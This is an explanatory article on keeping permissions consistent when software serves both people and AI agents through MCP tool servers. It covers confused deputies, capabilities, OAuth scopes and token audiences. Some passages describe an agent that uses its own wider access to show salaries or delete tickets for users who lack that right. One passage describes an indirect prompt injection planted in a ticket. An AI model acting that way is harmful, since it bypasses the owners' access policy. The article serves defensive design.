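# Keeping permissions consistent when software serves both AI agents and people

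## Agent-facing and human-facing interfaces to the same software

Many software projects now offer two kinds of interface to the same data. People and their programs use the human-facing interface, which consists of web pages, command-line tools and code libraries. The agent-facing interface is for AI agents, applications in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. It is usually a tool server, a program that offers agents a list of operations they can call, such as "search tickets" or "delete ticket". A project normally has one policy about who may do what, and it applies to both interfaces. Whether both interfaces enforce that policy depends largely on where the developers put the permission check, the code that decides whether a caller may perform a given action on a given resource.

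A hypothetical small company tracks bug reports in software that has a web page, a Python library and a tool server, all of which pass requests to one central service that stores the tickets. Of the three employees who use it, Ana may read tickets, Ben may read and edit them, and Chloe may read, edit and delete them. A request to delete ticket 17 can come through any of the three interfaces.

### Where the permission check sits

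When Chloe signs in to the web page, the service gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request. When she presses Delete, the browser sends a deletion request for ticket 17 with the cookie. The service first establishes who is calling (authentication) by matching the cookie to Chloe's account. It then decides what the caller may do (authorization) by looking up whether that account may delete ticket 17. Chloe's account has that right, so the service deletes the ticket. Ben's page has no Delete button, but if his browser sent the same deletion request with his own cookie, the service would authenticate him and then refuse the request.

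Ben could also write a short Python script that gives the library his access token, a credential sent with each request, and calls the library's delete function. The library sends the service a web request with Ben's token attached, and the service refuses it as before. The library has no permission check and needs none, because the service does the checking using the caller's token.

A Python library for Jira, the ticket tracker made by the software company Atlassian, works in this way. In the *Examples* page of its documentation, the caller supplies an email address and token when creating the client, and a later call to `issue.delete()` removes a ticket. A customer's complaint on Atlassian's developer forum, *Breaking update to default project permission schemes*, shows where the decision falls. The customer's automated tests suddenly failed to delete tickets, and Jira answered with status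 403, the web's standard code for a refusal, and a message about missing permission. Nobody had touched the tests. The customer blamed a change in Jira's default project permissions, and a change there could only have that effect if Jira's own service made the check. (A library that opens the database directly is a different matter, since it skips the service and any check inside it.)

When Ben asks his AI assistant to delete ticket 17, the language model picks the `delete_ticket` tool and the assistant sends a call to the tool server. The tool server is a separate process, so it must make its own request to the tracker service, with a credential attached. If it attaches Ben's token, the service refuses, as it refused his script. But the developers may have given the tool server a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. That account probably has the right to delete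 tickets, because Chloe needs the delete tool to work. In that case the service authenticates the service account, finds that it may delete tickets, and deletes ticket 17 for Ben. The service checks the service account's permissions and not Ben's, so only a further check on Ben inside the tool server would stop the deletion. Security researchers call a program in the tool server's position a confused deputy.

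Tool servers use credentials that belong to either a user or a service account. GitHub tells users of its local tool server to put a personal access token in an environment variable. Atlassian's *Configuring authentication via API token* describes two options, a token that a user creates and a service account key that an administrator creates.

### The Model Context Protocol

The common standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) presented it as an open replacement for the custom connections developers had been building for each new data source. MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025.

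The protocol has three participants: the host, the client and the server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the AI application, and it creates a separate client for each server it connects to. The client is the part of the application that sends requests, and the server is the program that offers tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client to connect to the server of the error-tracking service Sentry and another to connect to a server for local files.

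The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* defines the two main requests. The client sends `tools/list` to find out which tools are available, and the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The language model reads this list and selects a tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, which in the tracker would be `delete_ticket` and the number 17. Neither value identifies the person behind the request. Requests normally also carry the client software's name and version, but those are for debugging and compatibility, and they would be the same for Ana and Chloe. The server can tell Ana from Chloe only if it receives a credential that belongs to one of them.

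How that credential arrives depends on the type of connection, and the Model Context Protocol has two standard types. Over stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through those streams. Over Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to the server's address. A stdio server typically has one client, while a remote HTTP server typically has many.

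Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a stdio server takes its credentials from its environment, while an HTTP server that uses the protocol's optional authorization rules receives an access token with every request. So if Ben starts a local server on his laptop with his own token, the server has his permissions, and if he uses a token borrowed from an administrator, it has the administrator's. A remote server for the whole company serves Ana, Ben and Chloe at once, so it has to identify the caller on each request.

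The specification also uses separate error codes for authentication and authorization. An HTTP server returns status 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but its permissions are insufficient. If Ben has a valid token, he won't get a 401, but he still may not be allowed to delete ticket 17. A developer who tests only that the server rejects missing or invalid tokens hasn't tested whether it enforces permissions.

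MCP has spread quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) counted more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the packages developers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from a little over 90 million a year earlier. These numbers are a poor guide to how many tool servers exist, because automated build systems download the same package many times. The directory for Anthropic's Claude assistant provides a lower bound, since it listed over 950 servers in July 2026, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). Tool calls from ChatGPT users also grew, reaching 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which does not give the absolute number.

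### Consistency and the permission gap

Two sets make it possible to say precisely when the interfaces agree. For a user u, let H(u) be the set of action-and-resource pairs that the project's policy allows. For Ben and ticket 17, H(Ben) = {(read, 17), (edit, 17)}. Let G(u) be the set of pairs that the same user can bring about through the agent-facing interface. The interfaces are consistent for u if

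G(u) ⊆ H(u),

that is, if everything u can do through the agent is something the policy allows u to do. The permission gap is whatever is left over, G(u) minus H(u): the pairs that the agent-facing interface permits and the policy denies. The project as a whole is consistent if the gap is empty for every user.

If the tracker's tool server offers tools for reading, editing and deleting, uses one service account with full rights, and doesn't check permissions itself, then G(u) contains all three actions for every user. If the developers then remove the delete tool but change nothing else, G(u) shrinks to reading and editing, again for every user. If they then restore the tool and have the server attach each caller's own token, the tracker service checks that caller's permissions.

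| User | H(u) on ticket 17 | Gap: service account, all three tools | Gap: service account, no delete tool | Gap: caller's own token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | edit, delete | edit | none |
| Ben | read, edit | delete | none | none |
| Chloe | read, edit, delete | none | none | none |

A single server without the delete tool gives the three users different results. Ana's agent access is wider than the policy allows, because she can now edit. Ben's matches the policy. Chloe's is narrower, because she can delete tickets on the web page but not through her agent. This may annoy Chloe, but it counts as consistent, since the definition requires only that the agent give users no access beyond what the policy allows.

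Chloe's row is empty because she may already do everything, so no tool server could give her more. A developer who tests a new server from an administrator's account will therefore never find a gap in this tracker, which is why Ana's account is the one to test with.

The server's permissions can also be both wider and narrower than the policy's. If the server offered only reading and deleting, Ben would lose an action the policy allows him and gain one it doesn't. This would be a permission gap even though he would still have two actions on ticket 17, the same number the policy gives him.

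The resource in each pair matters as much as the action. Suppose the tracker also holds ticket 52, about payroll, which only Chloe may read. If a tool server offers only a read tool but uses the all-powerful service account, Ana can read ticket 52 through it, so (read, 52) is a permission gap. Because G(u) is defined by what a user can "bring about", it depends on a tool's effects and not its name. For example, a tool named `merge_duplicates` that copies one ticket's text into another and then removes the original can delete tickets, so (delete, 17) belongs in G(u) for anyone who can use it to remove ticket 17.

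Some agent mistakes are not permission gaps. For example, Chloe's agent might misread her request and delete the wrong ticket, but Chloe had the right to delete that ticket herself.

In its description of its tool server, which covers Jira among other products, Atlassian promises that "the server never grants access beyond what the user already has". For a person who signs in personally, this means G(u) ⊆ H(u). Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* extends the promise to every way of connecting, but states it in terms of the authenticated user. When a company connects an agent with a service account's key, the authenticated user is presumably the service account, so the promise limits the agent to that account's permissions, which may be more than those of the employee typing the request.

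Tool servers can also deliberately narrow agent access. Atlassian's tokens carry scopes, which are named sets of permissions, and Jira has separate agent scopes for reading, writing, searching, deleting and managing. If a token's scopes cover the set of pairs S, and the server enforces both the scopes and the user's own permissions, then G(u) is contained in the overlap of H(u) and S. Chloe could leave the delete scope out of her token and keep her right to delete on the web page. GitHub's hosted server has a read-only switch with a similar effect.

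### Why the policy and not the screen

H(u) is defined by the permission policy because screens are an unreliable record of that policy, though it would be simpler to define H(u) as whatever the user can do on the web page. *Delete Issue Permissions with Project Roles* (Stanczyk, 2025) describes a Jira project in which users in a new role, with permission to delete, could remove tickets from the list view and from a ticket's own page but not from the backlog view. If the screen defined H(u), these users would both have and lack the right to delete the same ticket. Under the policy, they have that right because their role includes the permission, so an agent that deletes a ticket for one of them does not create a gap.

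Jira also allows unintuitive combinations of permissions. A user may be allowed to create tickets in a project but not to browse it, and Atlassian's *Managing project permissions* warns that such a user will not be able to see the tickets they create. H(u) therefore includes creating a ticket but not reading it. A tool server that let this user create a ticket and then look it up would have a small permission gap, which is easy to miss because most people would expect to be able to read what they had just written.

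Hiding the Delete button from Ben spares him a pointless click, but it doesn't enforce permissions. Suppose the tracker's developers had relied on the hidden button and left the permission check out of the service. Ben's Python script could then delete ticket 17, and so could a tool server that correctly attached his token. Comparing the library with the tool server would show no difference, because both would allow a deletion that the policy forbids. Comparing the tool server with the policy would show a gap of (delete, 17). The fix belongs in the service, where it would correct both routes.

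The same mistake is possible on the agent's side. The Model Context Protocol lets a server tailor its tool list to the caller, for instance by returning only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The tracker could therefore leave `delete_ticket` out of Ben's list, which is equivalent to hiding his button. The protocol separately requires servers to "implement proper access controls", and the tracker still needs to check his permissions when a call arrives, whether or not the tool was on the list.

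## The confused deputy problem

When the tracker's tool server deletes ticket 17 for Ben, the tracker service follows its own rules, but the deletion still violates the policy. Programmers ran into this kind of failure decades before AI agents existed. The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. A deputy here is a program that holds permissions from more than one source, typically its own and those of the person it is working for. It becomes a confused deputy when a request leads it to use the wrong permissions.

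### The compiler and the billing file

The events took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before the article. Hardy calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, from a directory named SYSX. They could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file named STAT in SYSX. To let it write there, the staff gave the compiler "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

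Tymshare's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system found the compiler's home files license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The customer had no right to write to BILL, so the write relied on the compiler's authority. The staff had granted that authority so the compiler could record statistics, but the compiler used it to write the customer's output. Yet each step followed the rules. Customers could name an output file, the compiler was supposed to write to whatever file they named, and the operating system was supposed to let the compiler write in SYSX.

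Hardy considers and rejects several repairs to the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to files in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people might have legitimate access to files in that directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another one appeared. The output code was correct until the staff added the license, and they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem.

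The same accident can happen with tool servers. A `delete_ticket` function that is safe while the server attaches Ben's token becomes unsafe when someone switches the server to a service account, even though the function's code hasn't changed.

Tymshare's programmers then added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would now fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file were also becoming unmanageable. Each new permission created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they required fourteen "ands" and "ors".

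### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler gave the operating system only a file name, without indicating which permission it meant to use, and the operating system accepted any permission that fitted. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open if the right person walks up to them. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, because a program opens a file by name and presents no credential with the request.

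Ambient authority is hard to avoid in a system built on access lists. An access list is stored with a resource and records who may use it, so programs must refer to the resource by a separate name that carries no permission. Anyone can pass such a name to a program that has more permissions than they do, which is what the Tymshare customer did. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. In Hardy's preferred design, the compiler writes statistics using its own capability for STAT, and writes debugging output using a capability for the output file that the customer supplies. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler, and the compiler has none of its own, so nobody has to write a rule about file names to protect BILL.

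A Unix file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, is close to a capability. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* use file descriptors to fix the problem in Hardy's case. A small launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher does not have permission to write to the billing file, it cannot obtain a descriptor for that file to pass to the compiler.

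Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs refer to resources, which is where the compiler went wrong. They object that textbooks often leave this out by presenting the two as different ways of storing the same table, with users down the side and resources across the top. They also answer two common complaints about capabilities, that they spread without control and that nobody can take them back. In the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has access to. Someone who may want to end the access later can hand out a forwarder, an intermediary that relays requests to the real resource, and then switch it off.

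Hardy reports that capabilities also worked well in practice. His colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. But he says that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

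MCP tool calls resemble Hardy's original system more than his replacement. A call to `delete_ticket` with the number 17 names a ticket but carries no permission to delete it. Some servers also issue handles for things like shopping carts, and the client sends these handles back with later calls. A hard-to-guess handle could serve as a capability, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* rules this out for servers that use authorization. They must not treat possession of a handle as proof of who is calling, and they should tie each handle to its user.

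Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program that is free of the problem. For every protected location, either an attacker's choices make no difference to what ends up there, or the attacker could have written the same value directly. Capabilities meet this test when the attacker has to name the target, as the Tymshare customer did. They can fail it when the deputy already holds the capability for the target and the attacker only influences what it writes. In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. The paper compares this to a web server that passes a visitor's hostile text into a database.

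Their alternative is to track provenance by labeling each value with the least trusted party that influenced it. The system refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected location. The full version also tracks influence through a program's branches, such as when an attacker's yes or no determines which of two numbers the program writes. It prevents every confused deputy in their model but adds more run-time overhead. It also requires a way for developers to mark some influence as intended, because a customer's source file, for example, has to affect the customer's bill.

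### The condition for AI agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem for AI agents in terms of a permission graph. Its nodes are users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is the set of permitted connections, so that (a, b) ∈ R means a may access or influence b. When an agent takes an action that accesses some target, it is a confused deputy if

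(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user has signed in and started the task. In words, the user lacks access, the agent has it, and the agent goes ahead.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own access to answer a request the employee had no right to make. The employee need not have tricked anyone, and may not know that the salaries are off limits. The agent should have applied the employee's permissions instead of its own. Checking the employee's identity more carefully would not help, because the agent has already identified the employee.

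In the terms used for the tracker, (read, salaries) is in G(u) but not in H(u), so it is a permission gap. But the graph is less detailed than those sets because its connections do not distinguish between kinds of access. Ben may only read and edit ticket 17, but (Ben, ticket 17) belongs to R, so the condition does not flag an agent that deletes the ticket for him. A developer using the condition for a tracker should therefore apply it to each action separately.

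The framework's other requirements may also fail to enforce this condition. Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of source authorization, their requirement that instructions come from authenticated sources. But the employee has signed in, which formally meets that requirement. Another requirement, data isolation, might catch the query, because it requires a permitted connection between whoever supplied the query's content and the database that receives it. The query fails if the system attributes the content to the employee, who has no such connection, but goes through if the system attributes it to the agent, which worded the query and does have one. Testing the two-part condition directly is safer.

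### Three deputies in an agent system

People use "confused deputy" for at least three different faults in agent systems, and a repair for one does little for the others.

| Deputy | Whose authority it uses | Who should not have had it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server with a service account | The service account's | The user making the request | May this user do this to this resource? |
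| MCP proxy that reuses consent | The user's, at an outside service | The client asking for access | Did the user approve this client? |
| Language model that reads untrusted text | The user's or the agent's | The author of the text | Did this instruction come from the user? |

The tool server is the closest to Hardy's compiler. The service account corresponds to the home files license, and the ticket number corresponds to the file name. But the compiler also had the customer's authority available and lacked only a way to select it, so switching between the two authorities could work. A tool server that receives no credential from Ben has only the service account's authority, which is why the choice of credential matters.

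The flaw in an MCP proxy concerns consent. The Model Context Protocol defines this kind of proxy as a tool server that connects MCP clients to another company's service. Suppose Ana uses one to reach her online calendar. The calendar company uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to their account without sharing their password. Ana signs in at the company's authorization server and approves the proxy, which then receives a token. Each program that uses OAuth has a client ID, but the calendar company sees only the proxy's ID, no matter which AI application Ana is using with the proxy.

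The official guidance says the fault is possible only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside authorization server.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves dynamically, each receiving its own client ID from the proxy.
- The outside authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, to remember the user's consent.
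- The proxy does not obtain consent for each client before it forwards the user to the outside authorization server.

Under these conditions, Ana's approval of one AI application can count as approval of another that she has never heard of. The calendar company's cookie records that she approved the proxy but not which client she had in mind, because every client reaches the company under the same ID. Only the proxy can tell the clients apart, so it has to record which clients she has approved.

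The guidance therefore requires the proxy to store a list of approved client IDs for each user and to check it before starting the calendar company's sign-in process. A new client is not on Ana's list, so the proxy must show her its own page, even if the calendar company's cookie is still in her browser. The page must name the client, list the permissions it wants and give the address where the tokens will be sent. If she refuses, the process stops. Recording consent per client makes the fourth condition false, and the fault occurs only when all four hold. If the proxy keeps its record in a cookie, the cookie must identify the specific client, because a cookie that records only that the user has consented would bring the fault back.

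The protocol's 2026-07-28 version deprecated dynamic registration. The second condition will disappear as developers drop the feature, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires these proxies to obtain consent for each dynamically registered client.

In MCP documents, "confused deputy" usually refers to this proxy fault. The guidance also uses the term for servers that forward tokens they should not have accepted, which the protocol forbids. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, likewise explains its confused deputy entry in terms of proxies that can bypass per-client consent. A developer who follows this advice fully can still have a tool server that deletes ticket 17 for Ben, because Ben may have properly approved his AI assistant. The formal condition for agents misses the opposite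 problem. It does not detect an unapproved client using Ana's access to her own calendar, because Ana does have that access.

With a language model, the problem comes from the material it reads. Suppose Chloe asks her agent to summarize the open tickets, and one of them contains an email from an outsider with instructions for AI agents. Shen and colleagues write that the model cannot reliably distinguish retrieved data from commands to obey. If the agent follows the email and deletes a ticket, it uses Chloe's permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Attaching Chloe's own token to the call, which solves the problem in Ben's case, doesn't help here, because the tracker service checks Chloe's permissions and they allow her to delete the ticket.

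An agent sometimes has to follow instructions written by strangers. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The oven temperature comes from an unauthenticated source, but the user wants the agent to act on it. They therefore count an action as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires judging whether an action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat that judgment as an ideal function, which real defenses can only approximate.

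### Authority that can only shrink

Two papers from 2026 approach the problem by following permissions along a whole chain of calls. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, models a request as a series of steps, such as a user's instruction, an agent's plan, a tool call and a database query. Each step i carries a set Cᵢ of permitted pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource. The first set, C₀, is the part of the user's permissions that the user selects for this request. A move from one step to the next is valid only if the new step really is a continuation of the previous one and

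Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

Each step can pass on only permissions it has, so by induction Cₙ ⊆ C₀ for a chain of any length. A confused deputy would have to use a pair that is missing from C₀. No later set can contain such a pair, so no valid execution contains a confused deputy.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, illustrates this with a request that carries only (read, A) and a deputy that independently holds (write, B). Every later set in the chain must be a subset of {(read, A)}, so the deputy cannot validly write to B as part of this request. It may still use its (write, B) permission in its own work.

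The proof is very short, and Gallo acknowledges that the shrinking result is close to its definition. The earlier paper has a more informative result about systems that lack the rule. Suppose a permission check looks only at what a program holds, and the deputy holds (write, B). The check must then allow both or refuse both when the deputy writes to B for its own purposes and when it does so because of a stranger's request. Gallo concludes that a system with such a check cannot exclude confused deputies if deputies have permissions of their own. Since services need their own permissions, he would give up the check and have the system consider which request caused the action.

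C₀ covers what the user may cause to happen, which can be more than the user may do directly. A shopper has no authority over a bank's systems but is entitled to cause a payment, so a payment service that moves the money is acting within the shopper's request. Similarly, the tracker's tool server could delete a ticket for Chloe through a service account without being a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics as part of its own housekeeping, so that write belongs to a separate chain that starts with the compiler.

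The model also applies to language models that follow instructions in what they read. If a user's request carries only permission to summarize a document, deleting a file is invalid, even if the document contains an instruction to delete it. How much this helps depends on how narrow C₀ is. If Chloe's assistant starts every request with all of her permissions, (delete, 17) is in C₀ and the rule does not block a deletion prompted by an outsider's email. The system that starts the chain has to choose a smaller C₀ for each task, because the model does not specify one.

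The theorem defines which executions are valid, but software that never checks validity can still write to B. Gallo adds two assumptions to draw a conclusion about real systems. Complete mediation means that every action on a protected resource passes through the check. Causal attribution means that the system assigns every action a request causes to that request's chain. If both hold, no request can cause an action outside its C₀.

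Causal attribution is the harder of the two, as Hardy's own case shows. The compiler could open BILL as if for housekeeping, in a new chain that starts with its own permissions. Permissions don't grow within that chain, so the write is valid there, even though a customer's request caused it. Gallo says that Hardy's case falls within this limitation. Stored data causes the same difficulty. Suppose Ben's request adds ticket 17 to a cleanup list, and a nightly job with its own account deletes everything on the list. The job starts a new chain hours after Ben's has ended, and a system that tracks only direct calls will not connect the two. Rajani and colleagues' provenance labels address this kind of influence. Gallo also suggests tracking information flow, though he notes that ordinary tracking may miss hidden channels.

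PIC-X, an open-source program based on the model, enforces only part of it. According to Gallo's description of version 0.2.3, it checks that permissions only shrink from step to step. It does not observe one program handing work to the next, so any approved program that obtains a chain's token and meets the chain's conditions can continue the chain, even if no one meant it to. It also does not tie the token to a particular request or check for revocation. Whoever installs PIC-X is responsible for complete mediation. In the tracker's case, the developers would have to make the service refuse every request without a PIC-X token, including those from the tool server's old service account.

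## What the Model Context Protocol requires about permissions

A tool server can apply Ben's permissions only if it knows that Ben is calling. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol addresses this with detailed rules on how a client obtains a token and which tokens a server may accept. It has very little on whether the person the token identifies may take a specific action, such as deleting ticket 17.

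The current version of the Model Context Protocol is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. The draft of the next version contains only minor changes so far. Its change list includes a newer reference to another standard and a restored field that the maintainers had dropped by mistake. According to the roadmap of November 16, 2026, they now plan to release the next version on March 30, 2027 instead of in December 2026.

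The specification marks its rules as "must", "should" or "may". Anyone who claims to follow the protocol has to obey the "must" rules, can make exceptions to the "should" rules, and is free to ignore the "may" rules. Several of the rules that matter most for permissions are only "should" or "may" rules.

### From refusal to result

Suppose the tracker's developers run their tool server at a web address and have adopted the protocol's optional authorization rules. These rules build on OAuth and involve a client, a resource server and an authorization server. The client is part of Ana's AI application. The tool server is the resource server, because it guards the resources that the client requests. The authorization server signs Ana in and issues tokens. It can be part of the tool server or a separate product, and the protocol does not cover how it works internally.

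The Model Context Protocol authorization specification sets out what happens when Ana connects for the first time:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses with status 401, and its reply normally gives the address of a metadata document. The reply should also list the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client fetches the metadata document, which names the authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and for obtaining tokens.
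3. The client identifies itself with a client ID. The protocol now favors using a web address where the client's makers publish a description of it, which the authorization server can fetch and check. The client can also use an ID agreed in advance or, for older authorization servers, register dynamically.
4. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the tool server and the scopes. Ana signs in and approves.
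5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, and the tool server answers it.

The client must attach the token to every later request too. It must put the token in a header and never in the web address, where logs could record it.

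Two safeguards protect the code in step 5. Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret and sends the authorization server only a hash of it, a scrambled form that cannot be turned back into the secret. The client reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. This technique is called PKCE. A client must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for it.

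The other safeguard is a check on which server issued the code. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code that came from an honest one. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client would hand over the secret as well. The client therefore records which authorization server it is about to use and compares that record with the issuer named in the reply. If the two differ, the client must stop. But authorization servers only "should" include their names in replies, and a client may proceed when a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will. The maintainers expect to change this "should" to a "must" in a later version.

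The scopes in step 4 depend on how the tracker's developers set up the first two steps. If the 401 reply lists scopes, the client should request those. Otherwise it should request every scope in the metadata document's `scopes_supported` field. That field is meant to hold only the scopes needed for basic use, and the Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. If the developers made that mistake and left scopes out of the 401 reply, Ana's client would ask her to approve deletion the first time she connected, even if she only wanted to read a ticket. The authorization server may still grant fewer scopes than the client requests.

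### When a tool needs another scope

In the specification's example of a missing scope, a client holds a token with the scope `files:read`, and the language model selects a tool that writes to a file. The server should reply with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope that the operation needs, `files:write`. It should also repeat the address of the metadata document, and it can add a human-readable explanation.

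The client now needs a new token. If it asked only for `files:write`, the new token might not allow reading, and the next read would fail. It therefore asks for the union of the scopes it requested before and those in the reply:

{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}.

The user approves the larger set of scopes, the authorization server issues a new token, and the client tries the write again. The specification calls this a step-up. The client is responsible for remembering earlier scopes, so the server needs to name only those the current operation requires. If an operation needs two missing scopes, the server should name both at once so the user doesn't have to approve twice. The client should give up after a few failed attempts. A client that acts for itself, with no user to ask, may give up immediately.

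Servers must also account for broad scopes that include narrower ones. If a project defines `admin` to include reading, a server that checks only for the exact text `files:read` would wrongly reject an administrator's client.

Step-up authorization lets a client start with low-risk scopes and request others when a task needs them, so an attacker who steals an early token gains little access. But each step-up adds scopes, and the flow has no step for giving one back. An agent that Chloe uses for many kinds of work could eventually hold every scope the tracker offers.

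Approving a scope is also different from having a permission. Suppose Ben's token covers reading and editing, and his agent calls `delete_ticket`. The server replies that the call needs `tickets:delete`, and Ben approves this in his browser. If the authorization server grants the scope, his token now lets his client delete tickets on his behalf, but his role in the tracker, which records what the company allows him to do, has not changed. A server that checks only the scope would delete ticket 17 with Ben's approval even if his role doesn't allow it. The security guidance lists treating the scopes in a token as sufficient "without server-side authorization logic" as a common mistake.

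The specification uses status 403 both for missing scopes and for insufficient permissions. If the server's reply to Ben names a scope when the real obstacle is his role, his client will ask him, possibly several times, for an approval that cannot help. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools also let a server report a failure as an error inside an ordinary tool result, which the language model can read. They suggest this for failed calls to other services and for violations of business rules. If the server used this error to report that Ben's role does not include deletion, his agent could explain the problem to him. The specification doesn't state which of the two replies to use for a missing role.

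### Tokens for one server only

Ana's AI application may connect to several tool servers, including some she has little reason to trust. Suppose one of them, run by a small recipe company, uses the same authorization server as the tracker. If the tracker accepted any valid token from that authorization server, the recipe company could use the token Ana's client sent it to read her tickets.

The protocol prevents this by giving each token an audience, the server for which it is valid. Ana's client must name the tool server's address in a `resource` parameter, both when it asks for her approval and when it exchanges the code. An authorization server that supports the parameter then issues a token only for that address. The tool server must check that the token was issued for it and reject the token if not.

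Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that the parameter binds a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the parameter regardless. If the authorization server ignores it, the tool server must find another way to verify that the token was issued for that tool server. Before launch, the tracker's developers should confirm that their server refuses expired tokens and tokens issued for a different server.

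The client should give the most specific address it can. A company might run two tool servers at different paths on the same host, one for all staff and one for administrators. A token that names only the host would not distinguish between them.

A tool server must also never forward a client's token to another service. The tracker's tool server, for example, has to call a separate service that stores the tickets. Ben's client sends a token whose audience is the tool server. If the tool server passed that token on, that service would have to accept a token issued for a different program.

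The security guidance gives several reasons for the ban. If the tracker service accepts such tokens, clients can use them there directly, bypassing any rate limits or input checks in the tool server. The service may also treat a token as validated by the tool server, which has only relayed it. The service's logs may show requests as coming from the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through the tool server. Finally, a server that starts as a simple relay may later need its own controls, which are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

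The ban affects the earlier remedy, in which the tool server attaches Ben's own token to its request. That token must be a second token belonging to Ben, issued by the tracker service's authorization server for use at the tracker service. The tool server gets it by acting as an OAuth client. If the developers build the tool server into the tracker service, there is no second service to call, so the tool server doesn't need a second token.

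However, the ban does not require the second token to be Ben's. A service account's token also satisfies the rule, because it is a separate token from the right authorization server. The following comparison of the three possibilities assumes that the tool server does not check permissions itself and that the tracker service checks the account behind whatever token it accepts.

| Token sent to the tracker service | Allowed by the protocol? | Can Ben delete ticket 17? |
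|---|---|---|
| The one Ben's client sent | No | No |
| A second token belonging to Ben | Yes | No |
| The service account's token | Yes | Yes |

The protocol forbids forwarding tokens, although that design would have stopped Ben. The ban is still sensible because it protects the boundary between services. But a developer who complies by replacing the forwarded token with a service account, which is probably the quickest way, creates a permission gap that lets Ben through.

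### Tool lists and state handles

Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then keep information about the client in a session. The current version has no handshake or session. Each request carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and, if the server uses authorization, the token. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement explains the change mainly in terms of scale, because any copy of a server can now answer any request. The change also removes one place where a server might have stored an old decision about what Ana may do.

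The change led to a stricter rule for tool lists. A server may still tailor the list to the caller's authorization, but the list must not depend on which connection the request uses or on earlier requests over that connection. For example, the tracker could not offer a tool named `enable_admin_mode` that makes the deletion tool appear in the next list. Chloe sees the deletion tool on any connection because of the token she presents.

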